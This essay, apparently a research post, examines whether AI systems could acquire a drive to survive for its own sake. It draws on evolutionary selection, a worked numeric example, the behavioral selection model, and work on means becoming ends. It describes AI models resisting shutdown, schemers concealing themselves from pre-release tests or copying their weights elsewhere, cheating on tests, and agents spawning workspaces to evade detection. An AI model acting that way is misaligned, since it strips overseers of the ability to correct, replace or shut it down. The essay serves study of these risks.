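There are reasons to expect that some drive to survive for its own sake would remain. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that evolution made people especially afraid of dangers they can't safely learn about from experience, and deletion is such a danger, since a deleted agent can't try again. They also cite Robson's earlier argument that an agent that valued only descendants would have too few events to learn from, whereas one that liked certain foods would get feedback every day. In *Intrinsically Motivated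 Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues also found that rewards for intermediate aims did well in computational experiments.

Information about deletion can reach an AI lineage in other ways, though. Developers keep records of why they withdrew earlier models, and a new model's training data can include those records.

The abstract of *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2022), a philosophical paper, argues that an ultimate desire to help others is adaptive if it is reliable from one generation to the next, so that individuals need not learn it. The same reasoning may apply to a desire to survive. Staying alive was useful to nearly all the ancestors of any animal. For AI systems under human control, however, refusing to stop might protect a lineage from one owner and lead the next to ban it. A survival drive that ignored such differences would not be reliable in this sense.

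### A worked example

A terminal drive to survive can spread even if it rarely affects behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one variant has a terminal drive and another has instrumental self-preservation, and that survivors of both leave the same number of new copies. In 95% of cases, the two variants behave the same way and always survive. In the other 5%, people try to remove a copy, and the variants' different motives lead them to behave differently. The terminal variant survives 60% of these attempts and the instrumental variant survives none.

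The terminal variant's growth factor is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98, and the instrumental variant's is 0.95. By the odds formula, the terminal variant would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 148 generations.

Now suppose that people react to agents that refuse to go away by withdrawing related copies, and that this costs the terminal variant 10% of its copies per generation:

| | Instrumental variant | Terminal variant |
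|---|---|---|
| Growth factor with no withdrawal | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Growth factor after a 10% loss to withdrawal | 0.95 | 0.882 |

The terminal variant is now at a disadvantage, and if it started as half of the population, it would fall to about 2% in fifty generations. A much smaller reaction would cancel its advantage, because the drive helps only if withdrawal removes less than about 3% of copies per generation, the same detection threshold as in the model of removal.

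Here, selection works against a drive to survive for its own sake because the drive becomes visible when people want to replace the system. An owner may accept resistance from an agent that is halfway through a job, since it has to keep running to finish. An agent that resists after the job is done, or when a better successor is available, doesn't have that reason, and its owner is likely to suspect other faults.

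Planning ahead reduces the terminal variant's advantage further. Suppose two of the five percentage points come from shutdowns that are too quick for reasoning, and the other three from shutdowns when the work is done or a successor is ready. If the instrumental variant prepares for the quick shutdowns and also survives 60% of them, its growth factor rises to 0.962. The terminal variant's remaining advantage then comes entirely from resisting shutdown when it is no longer needed, and it keeps that advantage only if withdrawal removes less than about 2% of its copies.

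A drive to preserve one instance also protects the instance rather than the variant, which is what people copy. Hamilton's rule favours self-sacrifice most strongly among identical copies. Even some animals sacrifice themselves for relatives, such as the social insects Boudry and Friederich mention, which die defending their hive.

A drive to preserve the lineage would avoid this problem. An agent with such a drive would let its own instance end and would object only if its owners moved to withdraw the whole variant. Until then, they could easily mistake it for an agent that didn't care about survival at all.

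If nobody withdraws anything, as in uncontrolled copying, the terminal variant keeps its growth factor of 0.98 and wins. Its success in this example therefore depends mostly on how people respond. The 10% figure could be far too high for systems that nobody inspects.

### The behavioral selection model

The worked example compares whole variants, but training also selects among cognitive patterns inside a single model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) analyses this process. It defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, and a motivation as a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some result. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word "motivation" to predict behaviour, and don't claim that the network contains a part that corresponds to it.

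Reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever led to a high score, gives some patterns more influence and others less. To predict which patterns will guide an AI after release, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a diagram of causes and effects. They then ask which patterns act during training in ways that preserve their own influence. Three kinds do this equally well in their basic model:

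- Fitness-seekers value influence after release as an end, or something that directly causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers value something else, such as making as many paperclips as possible over the long run, and want influence because it would help.
- Kludges are patchworks of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that happen to add up to high reward.

Schemers would preserve themselves as a means to other goals. The closest thing to a drive to survive for its own sake is a fitness-seeker that values its own influence, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an influence-seeker. It would try to preserve its influence over the model's behaviour, which is not quite the same as preserving the model's existence. A kludge might have no concern with survival and could still produce an AI that people keep.

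All three kinds would do whatever training rewards most, so training scores can't distinguish them, but other considerations might. A schemer has to work out that keeping its influence will serve its goal, while an influence-seeker can skip that step. If training favours quick computation, that helps the influence-seeker's terminal drive for the same reason that reflexes help animals. Schemers may also sacrifice influence for their goals, for example by making a risky attempt to copy their weights elsewhere, whereas an influence-seeker would not knowingly sacrifice influence.

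Many different long-term goals would lead a system to scheme, so schemers may be more numerous among the possible results of training. One reader objected that such counting means little without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. Training may also favour kludges, which are collections of habits suited to particular situations, because such habits are fast and reliable. Models often never try the behaviour that would earn the most reward in training, and many still resemble the text predictors they started as when training ends. That favours motives already common in human writing, including a wish to stay alive.

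Developers select among models again when they test them before release. For instance, they can credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward will accept and reveal itself, while an influence-seeker will refuse, because accepting would prompt the developers to retrain it. Tests like this remove reward-seekers but can leave influence-seekers and schemers that are good at concealment. Mallen and Shlegeris note that these systems might still fail such tests, because they can't always tell a test from a real opportunity.

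A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains why motives matter even when systems behave identically in training. A system that cheats on tests because it wants power will seek power after release, while one that cheats out of narrow habit probably won't. Similarly, a system that stays on out of habit is unlikely to invent a new way to stay on when the old one fails.

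The post also concedes that the model leaves out reflection, which may be the main source of AI motivations, and that it gives little room to culture. People's ancestors faced much the same selection, yet people now differ greatly in how much they want status, risk or children. An AI that reflected on its survival drive might decide to keep it or get rid of it. If many instances shared a memory, one instance's conclusion could spread to the others without retraining. The model can't predict the outcome.

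### Means that become ends

An agent that protects itself as a means to other goals could also come to value survival for its own sake. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a schemer whose training only calls for pursuing reward might gradually lose its other goals, since it never uses them. Similarly, an agent that always had to protect itself to finish its work might keep protecting itself after losing its original reason to do so. Developers could make this less likely by training agents on cases where the right response is to stop, such as when the job is done or a better successor is available.

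People can cause the same confusion through the rewards they provide. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse an agent that moves between three states:

- A waiting state, worth 0 per step, which the agent can leave with only a small probability each time it tries.
- An intermediate state, worth −1 per step, which it must pass through and where it can also stay.
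- A goal state, worth a large reward M, after which it returns to waiting.

With M set at 100 and a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step, while an agent that stays in the intermediate state loses 1 per step. But if the agent learns its rewards from people and wrongly learns that the intermediate state is worth 5, staying there appears to earn 5 per step, against about 1.03 for moving on. The agent then stays there forever, although this is the worst thing it could do.

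Marklund and colleagues argue that the mistake is easy to make. People choose between options partly by thinking ahead, but a common method of learning rewards treats their choices as if they reflected only immediate benefits. They prove that when people compare single steps from the same starting point, this method gives each step the full value of everything it leads to. The same kind of error occurred in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to use a ladder to get a key. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward function rewarded it for getting close to the key.

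Marklund and colleagues also apply the idea to shutdown. If a person wants an agent to shut down, the learned reward may include credit for steps towards shutting down, and the agent may stay on so that it can keep taking those steps. They call this self-preservation as an end in itself, but by the usual definitions it is still instrumental, since the agent stays on to collect rewards for something else.

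A terminal drive could arise more directly if customers preferred agents that were still available when they came back, because availability helps them get work done. If the learned reward credited availability itself, training could produce an agent that valued staying on even when no work was left. This would happen within one training run, without competition between variants. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers a broader version, in which a fictional AI ends up valuing knowledge, power or resources because they were useful during training.

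Flawed training could therefore put a terminal drive into a model at once, and selection would only determine whether that model's descendants became common.

### Boudry's account of goals

Boudry thinks the discussion tends to confuse two meanings of "goal". In *What Does AI Want?*, he writes that evolved creatures have non-negotiable drives that hold in every context and belong to a coherent self that wants to continue. He says digital systems have narrow goals that depend on context and come with no wish for self-preservation. His essay for Human Progress gives the example of a chess program, which tries to win but won't resist being unplugged one move before checkmate.

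He concludes that people should give AI systems only conditional goals, which apply while the system is running and always give way to further instructions. He also suggests a rule that sets a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish to the extent that its own continuation is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. By that definition, a selfish AI has a terminal drive to survive, and an agent that only protects its current task is not selfish.

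*The Resource Frame*, Drexler's January 2026 revision of his earlier essay, attributes the difference between AI systems and animals to training, which he says doesn't reward a system for lasting. He accepts that long projects need lasting memory and skills, but argues that they don't need a lasting self. He also accepts that an AI can learn survival-seeking behaviour from human writing or from particular conditions, but expects developers to be able to correct that more easily than a drive like an animal's, which underlies all its other abilities.

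This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence by itself brings a wish to live, but it is less convincing as a description of current agents. Boudry writes that AI systems will sit idle until the end of time if nobody asks them anything, but Shkolnikov describes agents that already start work on a schedule, without anyone present. One reader told Boudry that agents now pursue goals for about an hour at a time and that this length doubles roughly every seven months. Another said the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had started many short-lived workspaces to avoid detection, and called this functional self-preservation. If the reader's account is right, the behavior fits an instrumental motive, or no motive at all, better than a fear of deletion.

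Self-preservation also doesn't require goals that stay the same across contexts, as Boudry describes. Mallen and Shlegeris cite Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and its own harmlessness in others. An agent that cares about one project for a week has a reason to avoid shutdown for that week, which is long enough to cause harm. A conditional goal removes this reason only if the condition works, and the agent has to learn the condition from training examples that can't cover every situation.

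The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defends talk of AI drives by saying that staff at leading laboratories speak of motivations because it helps them predict what models will do. Boudry replies that usefulness alone doesn't settle the dispute, which is over whether an AI's goals are coherent enough for it to count as one agent. That seems right, but knowing a motive can help predict resistance to deletion even if the motive isn't part of a coherent self. Mallen and Shlegeris's definition allows for this because it covers habits and passing aims as well as lasting ambitions.

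The rule against resistance has a similar weakness. Setting the reward to zero would teach an agent not to resist in situations like those in its training, as long as the training process detected the resistance. This training would not show whether the agent had stopped wanting to survive. An agent with a terminal drive to survive would have good reason to comply during training, because resisting would lead to more retraining.

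Boudry compares AI systems that had survived millions of rounds of blind selection to hardy weeds, which resist every attempt to get rid of them. Weeds have no instincts, so the comparison fits persistence without a motive better than a survival drive. Very simple programs couldn't act on such a drive. By Samuelson and Swinkels's reasoning, a survival drive would be most useful to systems that can pursue an aim in many situations but often misjudge what they would lose by being removed.
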